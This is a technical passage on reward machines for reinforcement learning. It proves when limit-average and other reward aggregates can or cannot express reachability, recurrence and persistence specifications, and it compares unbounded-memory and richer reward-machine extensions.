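Even reachability needs the one bit of memory that the two-state machines provide. Suppose a robot can go to a depot either directly or through a checkpoint with the label {b}. Once in the depot, it can only wait there. Both routes end with the same transition repeated forever, so an ordinary reward function gives them the same limit average, whatever the rewards on the way, even though one route satisfies ◇b with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. This problem does not arise in the four-state environment, because the robot stays at the goal and its current state shows that it has arrived.

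Le and colleagues prove a similar result for their car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Here the car can always go back, so it never gets stuck in a final state as the robot does in the depot. The environment has two states, *road* and *station*, and every action has a certain outcome:

- On the road, *continue* leaves the car on the road.
- On the road, *turn* takes it to the station. This transition has the label {p}, and all others have the empty label.
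- At the station, *turn* takes it back to the road.

Suppose some ordinary reward function R works, and let x be its reward for continuing on the road. A successful car continues for some finite time, visits the station once, returns and continues for ever. All but finitely many of its steps earn x, so its limit average is x, the same as that of a car that never visits the station. If the successful car is reward-optimal, so is the car that never refuels, although it satisfies the specification with probability 0. So no such R exists.

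A designer cannot choose rewards that make the right behaviour the only optimal one. Let y be the average of the rewards for driving to the station and driving back. If x is at least y, it is optimal to continue for ever, and otherwise it is optimal to shuttle between road and station for ever.

Every transition in the example is deterministic, and the designer may know all of them, so the proof does not depend on unknown probabilities. A designer who knows the whole MDP can always find suitable rewards with a reward machine, but not always with an ordinary reward function.

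The general reason is that ordinary rewards never require the agent to have memory. *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* proves that a finite MDP has an optimal deterministic positional policy whenever the score of a run ignores finite prefixes and interleaving two runs never scores higher than the better of the two. The limit average meets both conditions. The car has only two deterministic positional policies, always continuing and always turning, and neither visits the station exactly once. So whatever the rewards, some optimal policy fails the task.

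A reward machine with three states solves the problem by counting visits to the station as none, one, or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 for continuing on the road when the count is one, and 0 for everything else. A car that visits the station exactly once then has a limit average of 1, and any other car has 0. A positional policy on the product MDP can turn before the visit and continue after it. The count could also come from the labels alone, so this is another task that an ARM can express.

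### Properties that ignore every finite prefix

"Exactly once" depends on events at particular moments, which do not affect the limit average. Recurrence and persistence are prefix-independent, meaning that adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether they hold. Even so, *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) remarks that numeric rewards on transitions cannot generally encode such objectives.

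Some of them fail for the same reason as the petrol station example. Suppose a hall lies between two chargers and the robot must visit both infinitely often. A deterministic positional policy always goes from the hall to the same charger, so it fails the task. But for every ordinary reward function, some policy of this kind is optimal.

Le and colleagues give a counterexample in which the robot needs no memory at all. Its specification is the plain recurrence property □◇c, "c happens infinitely often". At the start, the robot has two actions:

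- *Commit* leads to a good state with probability p₁ and to a bad state otherwise. The robot then stays there for ever. Every further step in the good state has the label {c}.
- *Circle* leaves the robot at the start with probability p₂ and otherwise sends it on a detour. The step back from the detour to the start has the label {c}.

All other steps have the empty label. There are two deterministic positional policies, always committing and always circling. For each choice of p₁ and p₂, one of them maximises the satisfaction probability, but the designer does not know which.

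Suppose an ordinary reward function works for all p₁ and p₂. Let x be the reward for a step in the good state, w the reward for a step in the bad state, y the reward for looping directly back to the start, and z the total reward for taking a detour and returning.

1. **Both probabilities equal to 1.** Committing then leads to the good state with certainty and satisfies □◇c. Circling leaves the robot at the start for ever, and c never happens. The rewards must favour committing, so x is larger than y. (The published proof prints p₂ = 0 here, but its figure and its later formula both require p₂ = 1.)

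2. **Both probabilities slightly below 1.** The circling robot now takes the detour again and again, so it satisfies □◇c with probability 1. Committing satisfies it only with probability p₁, so circling is the right choice.

3. **The values.** Committing is worth p₁x + (1 − p₁)w. When the robot circles, each round takes one step and earns y with probability p₂, or takes two steps and earns z with probability 1 − p₂. Dividing the expected reward of a round by its expected length gives (p₂y + (1 − p₂)z) / (2 − p₂).

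4. **The contradiction.** As p₁ and p₂ approach 1, the value of committing tends to x and the value of circling tends to y. Since x is larger than y, committing earns more once both probabilities are close enough to 1. One of the two deterministic positional policies has to be reward-optimal, so it is committing, which violates the specification with probability 1 − p₁.

The most obvious reward function gives 1 for every step with the label {c}. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.9, committing gives an expected average reward of 0.6 and circling gives about 0.09, so a robot maximising this reward commits, despite a 40 per cent risk of never seeing c again. Even if p₂ is 0 and the robot takes the detour every time, circling gives only 0.5. The average reward depends on how often c occurs, whereas □◇c requires only that c occur infinitely often.

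This proof assumes that the designer doesn't know whether p₂ is below 1, whereas the petrol-station proof needs no such assumption. A designer who knew that p₂ was below 1 could give 1 for every step of circling, including the return from the detour, and 0 for everything else. A reward machine that reads states can detect this during the run by using one bit of memory to record whether the robot has ever taken the detour. It gives 1 for every step in the good state and, once the detour has occurred, 1 for every step of circling. Committing is then worth p₁, and circling is worth 1 if p₂ is below 1 and 0 if p₂ equals 1. These values equal the satisfaction probabilities. Le and colleagues' general machine for ω-regular objectives also records which transitions have occurred.

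## Why can no abstract machine with limit-average rewards express "infinitely often"?

The machine that solved the last example had to recognise which part of the environment the robot was in. An ARM reads only labels, so for □◇b it can base its rewards only on when b holds. Giving a reward of 1 each time b holds fails because the average then depends on how often b holds. An obvious improvement is to keep giving the reward for a while after each b.

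### Extending the reward after each b

For example, an ARM could give 1 whenever b holds and on the next two steps. It would need three states to record whether two, one or no rewarded steps are left.

Suppose the robot can choose between a patrol and a gamble. The patrol passes the charger once every 30 steps forever, so it satisfies □◇b with certainty. It earns a total reward of 3 every 30 steps, an average of 0.1. With probability 0.5, the gamble leaves the robot at the charger forever, so b holds at every step; otherwise, b never holds. The gamble therefore satisfies □◇b with probability only 0.5, but its expected average reward is also 0.5, so a robot that maximises reward chooses it over the patrol.

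A longer window corrects this choice, but the error returns when the visits are rarer. The table shows the patrol's average reward, which must exceed 0.5 to beat the gamble.

| Rewarded steps per visit | b every 30 steps | b every 3,000 steps | b every 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The window cannot be infinite either. A machine that gives 1 forever after the first b is the reachability machine, and under it a robot that charges once and never returns still earns the full average of 1. No window length works, because with any finite window, a robot that charges infinitely often but rarely earns too little.

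Alur and colleagues prove that for every ARM, there is an MDP in which some reward-optimal policy does not maximise the probability of □◇b.

### The proof

Suppose some ARM works for □◇b in every MDP. As in the proof for discounting, we can assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. We can also ignore machine states that are unreachable from u₀.

A cycle is a path through the machine that returns to its first state and visits no other state twice. A cycle is positive if all its labels are {b} and negative if all its labels are ∅. Every ARM has cycles of both kinds, because a finite machine that keeps reading the same label must eventually revisit a state. The average reward per step on a cycle C is written avg(C).

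**Positive cycles have a higher average reward than negative ones.** Take any positive cycle C₊ and any negative cycle C₋, and build a deterministic environment where the robot makes one choice, at the start. One action leads through a chain of states whose labels bring the machine to the start of C₊, and from then on b holds at every step. The other action leads in the same way to C₋, and from then on b never holds. The finite chains affect neither □◇b nor the limit average. The first action satisfies □◇b with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, so avg(C₊) must be larger than avg(C₋).

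The machine has only finitely many cycles, so every positive cycle earns at least ε more per step than every negative cycle, where ε is the smallest difference between any such pair.

**Rare b's add almost nothing to the average reward.** Every finite machine has a bottom strongly connected component, which is a set of states that the machine cannot leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. If the machine starts in such a component and reads only ∅, it eventually repeats a state, which gives a negative cycle C₋. Let u₁ be the first state of this cycle and k its length. If the machine reads a single {b} in u₁, it stays in the component, so some sequence of labels takes it back to u₁. We call this round trip D and its length k′.

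Consider the label sequence that goes m times round C₋, then once through D, and repeats this for ever. It satisfies □◇b because b holds in every repetition. Its average reward is

(mk · avg(C₋) + k′ · avg(D)) / (mk + k′) ≤ avg(C₋) + k′/(mk + k′).

We can choose m large enough that k′/(mk + k′) is at most ε/2. The sequence's average reward per step is then at least ε/2 lower than that of any positive cycle.

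**The final environment.** The robot again has one choice at the start:

- *Patrol* leads through a chain of states that brings the machine to u₁ and then produces the sequence with rare b's. Nothing is left to chance, so this satisfies □◇b with probability 1.
- *Gamble* leads to a positive cycle C₊ with probability p = 1 − ε/4, and otherwise to a dead end where b never holds.

Since no reward is negative, the gamble has value at least p · avg(C₊) ≥ avg(C₊) − ε/4. The patrol has value at most avg(C₊) − ε/2. Every reward-optimal policy therefore takes the gamble and satisfies □◇b only with probability p, although the patrol would satisfy it with certainty. This contradicts the assumption that the ARM works in every MDP.

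For the machine with the three-step window, the only positive cycle earns 1 and the only negative cycle earns 0, so ε is 1. The negative cycle has length 1 and the round trip has length 3, so m = 3 is enough. The recipe gives a patrol with b every six steps, which earns 0.5, and a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.75 and earns 0.75.

The environment in this proof depends on the machine, because the patrol needs a loop of mk + k′ steps, and this loop must be longer for an ARM with a smaller ε or longer cycles. The proof for discounting used the same states and actions for every machine and changed only the probabilities.

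### Memory and chance

The idea of making b rare is older than the theorem. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) used it in *Quantitative languages* for weighted automata, which assign a number to each infinite sequence, such as the limit average of the transition weights. A deterministic limit-average automaton is an ARM without an environment. They prove that limit-average automata cannot give all sequences that satisfy "infinitely often" higher values than all sequences that violate it, with a gap between the two sets of values.

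The proof also limits how much extra memory can help. Suppose an ARM has n states and its rewards lie between 0 and 1. If b holds only once after every 300n steps without it, the average reward is at most 0.01 above the supremum of what violating sequences earn. A machine with a thousand times as many states therefore still fails when b is about a thousand times rarer.

The step from sequences to policies matters because the failure for policies depends on chance. If an ARM gives 1 for each b, a sequence that eventually repeats a fixed block of labels forever has a positive average when the block contains b and an average of 0 when it does not. The ARM therefore ranks every satisfying sequence of this kind above every violating one, and a robot choosing between two such sequences chooses correctly. The robot errs only when it compares a low average that is certain with a high average that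 is merely likely.

An ARM can fail even without a gamble when a sequence never settles into a repeating block. If b holds at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it holds infinitely often, but the ARM that gives a reward of 1 for each b gives this sequence an average of 0, the same as a sequence without any b.

### Persistence fails in the opposite way

An ARM that gives 1 for each b barely penalizes rare lapses from persistence, ◇□b. A robot that leaves the charger for one step in every 100 earns an average of 0.99, although it is certain to violate ◇□b. A gamble after which b holds forever with probability 0.5, and otherwise never holds, earns 0.5 in expectation. A robot that maximizes reward therefore chooses to keep leaving the charger, which gives it no chance of satisfying the specification.

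The designer can try to punish each lapse by withholding the reward for nine more steps. This lowers the robot's average from 0.99 to 0.90, but if the robot lapses only once every 10,000 steps, its average rises to 0.999. Withholding the reward forever after the first lapse turns the ARM into the safety machine, which gives an average of 0 to a robot that leaves the charger once and then returns for good.

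The theorem of Alur and colleagues covers only recurrence. For persistence, *Quantitative Languages* proves that no deterministic limit-average automaton leaves a gap between the values of satisfying and violating sequences. Swapping the two labels in the argument above gives a proof for policies.

Suppose an ARM works for ◇□b in every MDP, with rewards between 0 and 1. Repeating a positive cycle forever satisfies ◇□b and repeating a negative cycle forever violates it, so positive cycles again earn at least some ε more than negative ones. In a bottom strongly connected component, let the machine read {b} until a state repeats. This gives a positive cycle C₊ of length k. From the first state of C₊, let the machine read a single ∅ and then labels that return it to that state. Call this round trip D and its length k′.

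Going m times round C₊ and once through D, for ever, violates ◇□b because every repetition contains a lapse. The average reward is at least

mk · avg(C₊) / (mk + k′) ≥ avg(C₊) − k′/(mk + k′).

For large enough m, this is at least avg(C₊) − ε/2, and therefore at least ε/2 above every negative cycle.

Suppose the robot can choose between this sequence and a gamble that leads to b forever with probability p = ε/4 and otherwise to a dead end where b never holds. In the dead end the machine settles into a negative cycle, so the gamble's expected average reward is at most ε/4 higher than that of the best negative cycle. The sequence with lapses earns at least ε/4 more than the gamble. Every reward-optimal policy therefore chooses the sequence with lapses and satisfies ◇□b with probability 0, although the gamble would satisfy it with probability ε/4.

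Recurrence and persistence do differ for nondeterministic limit-average automata, which can express persistence but not recurrence. *Quantitative Languages* gives a three-state automaton of this kind for persistence. It gives 0 until it guesses that the last lapse is over, then 1 per step, and 0 forever if another lapse follows. The value of a sequence is the value of its best possible run, so one run with a correct guess is enough. An ARM has only one run on each label sequence, so it cannot use this method for persistence.

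### One component, one average

Both failures have the same cause. Suppose an ARM works in every MDP, and consider the sequences that eventually repeat a fixed block. All satisfying sequences of this kind must have the same average reward. If one had a higher average than another, a gamble on the first could have a higher expected average than the certainty of the second, provided the gamble was likely enough to succeed. The violating sequences must also share a single, lower average. Otherwise, a certain violation with a higher average would be preferred to a gamble that has a small chance of satisfying the specification and otherwise leads to a violation with a lower average.

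An ARM thus has to produce exactly two averages on these sequences, one for success and one for failure. However, within a strongly connected component, every value between the lowest and highest cycle averages is the average of some sequence, which mixes a low cycle and a high cycle in the right proportion. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) uses this fact about deterministic limit-average automata. To avoid intermediate values, all cycles in a component must have the same average.

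No abstract machine with limit-average rewards can express □◇b or ◇□b. Once the machine is in a bottom component, it can read b at every step or never again without leaving the component. One of these continuations satisfies the specification and the other violates it, so they need different averages.

The delivery task in the previous section avoids the problem because its monitor never returns to a state it has left. Each state is therefore its own component, and "done" always gives a reward of 1 while the other states always give 0. The machines for reachability and safety have the same structure. A machine for recurrence must be able to change its verdict repeatedly, and the limit average then mixes the rewards for both verdicts.

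### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the machine has finitely many states, and uses this both to make a state repeat and to obtain a single ε for all pairs of cycles. It therefore does not cover machines with unlimited memory.

It also assumes that the machine is deterministic. *Probabilistic Weighted Automata* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) describes a two-state machine that tosses a coin. Each time b occurs, the machine moves with probability 1/2 to a state that gives 1 per step for ever. If b occurs infinitely often, the machine reaches that state with probability 1. The machine expresses "infinitely often" exactly if the value of a sequence is defined, as in the paper, as the largest average that the machine achieves with probability 1. It does not if the value is the expected average, because ten b's with none afterwards already give 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.999.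 A robot that maximises the expected average would therefore prefer visiting the charger ten times and never again to a gamble that satisfies □◇b with probability 0.99.

Both proofs also use an environment where the robot makes a choice it can never undo. There is no such choice in a communicating MDP, where the robot can get from every state to every other. Kazemi and colleagues point out that in a communicating MDP, specifications like □◇b, which no finite beginning can violate, have a satisfaction probability of either 0 or 1.

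The theorem rules out a single ARM that works for all MDPs, but not a translation that builds a different ARM for each floor plan. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le and colleagues, says the theorem rules out every translation from LTL into ARMs, which is more than it states. The stronger claim is still true, and an environment with five states is enough to show it.

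From the start state, the action *gamble* takes the robot permanently to a charger with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. The action *patrol* takes it to a waiting room. At each step there, it moves to a second charger with probability q and otherwise stays. From the second charger, it returns to the waiting room with probability r and otherwise goes to the dead end. Only the two chargers have the label {b}. Suppose the designer knows all this except p, q and r, and has found an ARM that works for all their values. Let x be the ARM's limit average when b holds at every step, and z when b never holds.

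- If p = 1 and q = 0, the gamble is right and the patrol never sees b. So x is larger than z.
- If q is above 0 and r is below 1, the patrolling robot ends up in the dead end with probability 1. The gamble is then right for every p above 0, however small, so the patrol can earn at most z.
- If q is above 0 and r = 1, the patrol satisfies □◇b with certainty. It is then right for every p below 1, so it must earn at least x.

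Such a jump in the patrol's value is impossible because the waiting room and the dead end both have the label ∅, so after each b the machine enters the same negative cycle whether the robot is waiting or stuck. When r is below 1, the patrol's value is the expected average of the negative cycle that follows the last b. When r = 1 and q is tiny, the robot spends nearly all its time waiting, and the patrol's value is close to the mean of these cycle averages over all visits. As r approaches 1, the number of visits before the dead end grows without limit, and the expected average after the last b tends to this mean. The mean is therefore at most z. For small enough q, the patrol's value at r = 1 is then less than x, which is a contradiction.

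So knowing the floor plan does not help a designer whose machine reads only labels. A machine that reads states can distinguish the waiting room from the dead end, so after the robot returns from the second charger, it could give a reward of 1 per step in the waiting room and 0 in the dead end. Neither the theorem nor the five-state argument rules out such machines.

Alur and colleagues therefore ask, in their Open Problem 1, whether some optimality-preserving translation can turn every LTL formula into a reward machine with limit-average rewards. Neither restriction of their theorem applies here, since the designer may fit the machine to the floor plan and let it read states. Le and colleagues answered the question in 2024 with a construction that works for every ω-regular objective.

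## Would another way of aggregating rewards, or more memory, remove the limit?

The theorem of Alur and colleagues assumes that the ARM reads only labels, that it has finitely many states, and that the limit average turns its rewards into one number. Changing either of the last two assumptions allows a single ARM to express □◇b in every finite MDP.

### Other aggregates

An ARM without an environment is a deterministic weighted automaton. It reads an infinite sequence of labels and produces an infinite sequence of rewards, which some function then reduces to one value. In *Quantitative Languages*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger compare five such functions. Two are the limit average and the discounted sum. The other three depend only on which rewards occur:

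- Sup is the largest reward that ever occurs.
- LimSup is the largest reward that occurs infinitely often.
- LimInf is the smallest reward that occurs infinitely often.

Take the simplest machine for b, which has one state and gives a reward of 1 if the label contains b and 0 otherwise.

| Labels | Sup | LimSup | LimInf | Limit average | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b at the first step, then never | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
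| b at every 30th step only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| b except at every 100th step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 9.99997 |
| no b for 100 steps, then always b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |

Sup is 1 exactly when ◇b holds, LimSup when □◇b holds, and LimInf when ◇□b holds. In every MDP, a policy's expected LimSup is therefore its probability of satisfying □◇b, and its expected LimInf is its probability of satisfying ◇□b. The limit average and the discounted sum give intermediate values that match none of the three specifications.

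With more memory, a limit-average machine can match any deterministic Sup machine. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger convert the Sup machine into a limit-average machine that remembers the largest reward so far and gives it at every step. This construction turns the one-state machine into the two-state reachability machine.

With LimSup, the order of expectation and limit matters. Suppose the robot is at the charger with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of other steps. With probability 1 it charges infinitely often, so its expected LimSup is 1. But the expected reward at every step is 0.1, so the lim sup of the expected rewards is also 0.1. A designer must therefore evaluate each run first and then take the expectation.

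### What LimSup and LimInf miss

No finite ARM with LimSup rewards can express persistence. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger obtain this result by adapting the classical proof that deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise ◇□b, and the argument carries over to policies. Suppose such an ARM works, and let x be the lowest value of any sequence that satisfies ◇□b. After any finite history, staying at the charger forever would satisfy the specification, so a reward of at least x must appear after finitely many steps there. The robot can leave the charger for one step as soon as this happens, come back, wait for the next reward of at least x, and repeat this forever. It then violates ◇□b, but its LimSup is at least x. In an environment that offers only this sequence and a satisfying sequence with value x, the violating sequence is reward-optimal.

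Exchanging the two labels and reversing the order of the rewards shows that LimInf cannot express recurrence. So a designer would have to choose the aggregate to suit the specification, and neither aggregate can express a specification such as "charge infinitely often, and from some time on never enter the kitchen".

A parity condition covers all of these cases. The machine outputs a whole number at each step, and a run succeeds if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Deterministic automata with this condition recognise every ω-regular property. But 3 is then worse than 2, and 4 is better than both, so the numbers no longer act as rewards in the usual sense.

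LimSup is closer to an ordinary reward criterion, but Chatterjee and colleagues note in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* that a Büchi automaton is a LimSup automaton with rewards 0 and 1. Using LimSup therefore restates the specification without giving a standard algorithm something it can maximise. Q-learning, for example, updates its estimates by adding the current reward to the discounted value of the next state, but changing any single reward leaves the LimSup value unchanged.

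Another option is to run several ARMs at once and combine their limit averages. *Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) studies combinations built from maximum, minimum and sum, which can express more than a single machine can. Suppose one machine gives 1 at each step with b, another gives 1 at each step without b, and the value is the larger of their two limit averages. Every sequence that eventually repeats a block has a value of at least 1/2. But if steps with b and steps without b alternate in stretches, each as long as the square of the number of steps before it, both running averages keep returning to near 0, so both limit averages and their maximum are 0.

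Taking the maximum, minimum or sum of several machines' averages does not help with □◇b. If b occurs rarely enough, all the machines have nearly the same averages as on some sequence where b eventually stops occurring. The maximum, minimum or sum is then nearly the same too, so a safe patrol that rarely visits b still scores lower than a gamble.

### Thresholds on the average

A weaker use of a limit average is to ask only whether it reaches some threshold η. The sequences with value at least η form the machine's cut-point language. For limit-average machines, neither the family of cut-point languages nor the family of ω-regular languages contains the other.

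The one-state machine for b with η = 1 gives a cut-point language that is not ω-regular. A sequence can reach this threshold even if b fails infinitely often, as long as the failures become rare enough, for instance if they occur only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No finite automaton can accept exactly the sequences that reach the threshold. For every very long block of b's, some block from a fixed finite list takes the automaton through the same set of states and leaves it in the same final state. Replacing every long block with its short counterpart therefore doesn't change whether the automaton accepts, but b now fails often enough that the average drops below 1.

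Conversely, □◇b is ω-regular but is not the cut-point language of any finite ARM. Any threshold that excludes every violating sequence also excludes some satisfying ones, by the previous section's argument about rare b's.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove, however, that the cut-point language of a deterministic limit-average machine is ω-regular if the threshold η is isolated, meaning that for some ε > 0, no sequence has a value within ε of η. Every number between a component's lowest and highest cycle average is the value of some sequence, so an isolated η can't lie between them. All of a component's values are therefore on the same side of η, and whether a sequence is in the language depends only on the component where its run finally stays.

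Together with the previous section's argument about components, this shows that a finite ARM with limit-average rewards can express an ω-regular specification in every MDP exactly when the specification has a deterministic monitor whose verdict is the same throughout each component. The ARM gives reward 1 in the accepting components and 0 in the others. A run changes component only finitely often, so the verdict also changes only finitely often. These specifications are the combinations of safety and reachability properties by "and", "or" and "not". The delivery task is therefore about as complicated in kind as they get, and adding more stages does not change this.

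An isolated threshold also protects against small errors in the rewards. Changing every reward by at most ε changes a limit average by at most ε and a discounted sum by at most ε/(1 − γ). Without isolation, a small error can change the specification. If the machine for "average at least 1" gives 1.01 instead of 1 for each b, a robot that lapses once every 200 steps passes.

Requiring an isolated threshold is much more restrictive for discounted sums. Suppose γ = 0.9, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no sequence has a value within 0.01 of the threshold. After the first 66 steps, the remaining rewards add less than 0.01 in total, so they can't change which side of the threshold the value falls on. Discounted rewards with an isolated threshold can therefore express only specifications that are decided within a fixed number of steps.

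### Is recurrence too complex for an average?

The Borel hierarchy ranks sets of infinite sequences by how many alternating countable unions and intersections it takes to build them, starting from sets for which a finite prefix of a sequence decides whether it belongs. Reachability is on the first level, recurrence and persistence are on the second, and "the limit average of b is at least 1" is on the third.

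The limit average is thus above recurrence in the hierarchy, so the failure cannot come from a lack of topological complexity. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger note that Büchi languages can be reduced to limit-average languages by a rule that turns each input sequence into an output sequence. Each output symbol depends on a finite part of the input, and the output reaches the threshold exactly when the input is in the Büchi language. They also show that no finite automaton can carry out this rule.

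A reward machine with an unbounded counter can express □◇b, the property that b holds infinitely often, using a limit-average reward. Let k be the number of b's so far. The machine gives reward 0 until the first b. After that it gives 1, except that it gives 0 whenever k steps have passed since the last 0. If b eventually stops occurring, k stays fixed and the average is 1 − 1/k. If b holds infinitely often, k keeps growing, so the zeros become ever rarer and the average is 1. The average is therefore at least 1 exactly when □◇b holds.

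This machine separates satisfying from violating sequences perfectly, but it can still rank policies wrongly when outcomes are random. Charging ten times and never again earns 0.9, while a gamble that leads to b forever with probability 0.8, and otherwise to no b, earns 0.8. To rank these policies correctly, the machine must give violating runs an average of 0 even if they contain many b's.

### The longest-gap machine

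We can achieve this with two unbounded counters, one for the time since the last b and one for the longest gap so far between consecutive b's, which starts at 0. The machine gives a reward of 0 before the first b. After that, it gives 1 while the time since the last b is at most the longest gap, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose b holds at steps 3, 8, 10 and 20. The gap from 3 to 8 sets a record of 5, and the robot earns nothing during steps 4 to 7. The next gap is shorter than the record, so the robot earns 1 at every step in it. In the gap from 10 to 20, the robot earns 1 at each of steps 11 to 15 and 0 at each of steps 16 to 19, and the record rises to 10. From then on, the robot loses reward only if it goes more than ten steps without b.

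The following argument shows that this machine expresses □◇b in every finite MDP.

1. **Violating runs.** If b holds only finitely often, the longest gap stops growing. The rewards therefore become 0 forever soon after the last b, and the average is 0. By the dominated convergence theorem, violating runs contribute nothing in the limit to a policy's expected average. Satisfying runs contribute at most 1 each, so no policy earns more than its satisfaction probability.

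2. **The cost of waiting.** After the first b, the robot loses reward only during steps that extend the record. The number of zeros after the first b is therefore never larger than the longest stretch without b so far. If this stretch grows more slowly than the total running time, the average tends to 1.

3. **Positional policies.** Some positional policy maximises the probability of □◇b. This follows from the theorem in *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, since a score of 1 for infinitely many b's and 0 otherwise ignores finite prefixes, and interleaving two runs that both score 0 again scores 0. Under such a policy, the run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. If the set contains a b, then from each of its states the chance of seeing b within n steps, where n is the number of states, is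 at least some fixed δ > 0. Long gaps are therefore exponentially unlikely, and with probability 1 the longest gap in t steps grows only like the logarithm of t. So satisfying runs have an average of 1, and the policy earns exactly its satisfaction probability.

4. **Conclusion.** The highest achievable value equals the highest satisfaction probability. A policy that earns this value must have at least that satisfaction probability, by step 1, so every reward-optimal policy maximises the probability of □◇b.

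By the same inequality, a nearly reward-optimal policy is also nearly optimal for □◇b, as with the two-state machines for reachability and safety.

The patrol that scored lower than a gamble under every fixed window now earns 1, whether it passes the charger every 30 steps or every 300,000. Random visits also earn 1 in the limit, though the average can take a long time to rise. If b occurs at each step with probability 0.0001, the expected average is about 0.94 after a million steps and 0.999 after a hundred million.

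The machine also gives the right answers in the five-state environment where every finite ARM fails, even one chosen for that floor plan. The patrol earns 0 if the second charger can lead to the dead end, and 1 otherwise. The impossibility proofs do not apply because the counter keeps rising during a wait, so the machine never repeats a state. Capping both counters makes the machine a finite ARM, and it then fails once b is rare enough.

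The impossibility theorem therefore depends on the memory being finite. The extra memory serves only to compute the rewards. The positional policy in step 3 ignores both counters, so the robot does not need to remember anything. But if a learning algorithm treats the counters as part of the state, the product MDP is infinite, and the usual results about finite MDPs do not apply.

The construction extends to every specification that a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises. The machine runs the automaton on the labels and measures the gaps between visits to accepting states. For a robot that must visit two chargers infinitely often, the automaton can track which charger the robot must visit next and enter an accepting state each time the robot completes the pair. The optimal policy is positional on the product of the MDP and the automaton, so it needs only the automaton's memory.

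### What unlimited memory does not fix

The longest-gap machine undervalues some policies that satisfy □◇b. If a robot charges at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each gap is twice as long as the one before, and the robot's average reward is only 1/2. A translation is allowed to undervalue these policies because they are not reward-optimal.

Any other rule that reads only labels has the same problem if it gives every violating sequence an average of 0, however much memory it uses. After any finite history, a long enough stretch without b brings the running average below 0.01. Repeating such stretches, with a single b after each one, produces a sequence that contains infinitely many b's but has a lim inf average of at most 0.01.

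For persistence, an unbounded machine can give the right average on every run. After a lapse at step t, it gives reward 0 until step t². It gives reward 1 whenever no penalty applies. If the lapses stop, the average tends to 1. If they never stop, each lapse at step t brings the average to at most 1/t by step t², so the lim inf is 0.

But this machine fails under the definition of the limit average used for policies, which takes the expectation before the limit. A robot can pick the time of each lapse at random from an ever longer list of moments, spaced so widely that the penalty for a lapse at one moment becomes negligible before the next. At any late step, the penalty for its last lapse is then almost certainly negligible, so its expected average tends to 1, even though it violates ◇□b with probability 1. If we instead take the lim inf of each run and then the expectation, the machine's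 value equals the satisfaction probability for every policy.

### Richer reward machines

Several recent extensions of reward machines add memory or richer inputs, which lets a machine monitor more tasks. Most of them keep the discounted return, however, and no amount of memory removes the obstacle that discounting poses to reachability or recurrence.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) gives a reward machine counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such a machine could reward a robot for delivering exactly as many parcels as it has collected, however many that is, which no finite machine can check.

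Two counters of this kind are also enough to express □◇b with limit-average rewards. The machine divides time into phases of 1, 2, 3, … steps, using one counter to time the current phase and the other to build up the length of the next. It gives a reward of 1 at every step of a phase. If a phase passes without b, the machine gives 0 until b holds again and then starts the next phase. Once b stops holding for good, the machine gives rewards for at most one more full phase. Under an optimal positional policy, a satisfying run has only finitely many phases without b, because the chance of missing b shrinks exponentially with the length of the phase. The proof for the longest-gap machine then applies.

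A stack is a more limited form of unbounded memory, in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent entry. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a robot that must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine stores each move on the way in and removes it when the robot makes the opposite move on the way out. A machine with one stack can do strictly more than a machine with one counter, but a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program.

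The stack also shows that the machine may need much more memory than the policy. With four directions, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks of up to ten moves. On the way back, however, the robot needs only the top entry, which has five possible values, including "empty". Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether a policy that reads only the top k entries can do as well as one that reads the whole stack. They maximise a discounted return, but their definition also allows γ = 1. With γ = 1, the arrival machine's expected total is the probability of ever reaching the goal, so it expresses ◇b exactly. For □◇b, adding 1 for each b gives an infinite expected total to every policy with a positive probability of reaching the charger infinitely often, so the total cannot rank these policies by that probability.

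*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) lets the machine store values from the run and use them later. For example, if the robot has moved north by some distance y, its next move must be south by the same distance. Since y can be any number, the machine may have infinitely many states. The machine classifies each finite history as true, currently true, currently false or false, and treats both true and currently true as success, after which the task ends. This suits tasks with an end, but the robot can never finish □◇b. The return is again discounted.

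Other extensions keep the memory finite but change what the machine reads. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace labels with linear arithmetic conditions on the environment's state. Their robot must visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, and the machine recognises each place by its coordinates, so nobody has to write a labelling function. In a finite MDP, the reward machines of Alur and colleagues can already make these distinctions because they read the state directly. Symbolic reward machines help in continuous environments and reduce manual work. Krug and Neider use Q-learning with discounting.

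In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) go further by allowing conditions that combine different types of data. For example, a condition can require a warehouse robot to be within a given distance of an object whose identifier is "H123" and whose weight is below 10. The specification language applies to finite sequences, and the part they use compiles into an ordinary finite automaton. They too use discounted rewards.

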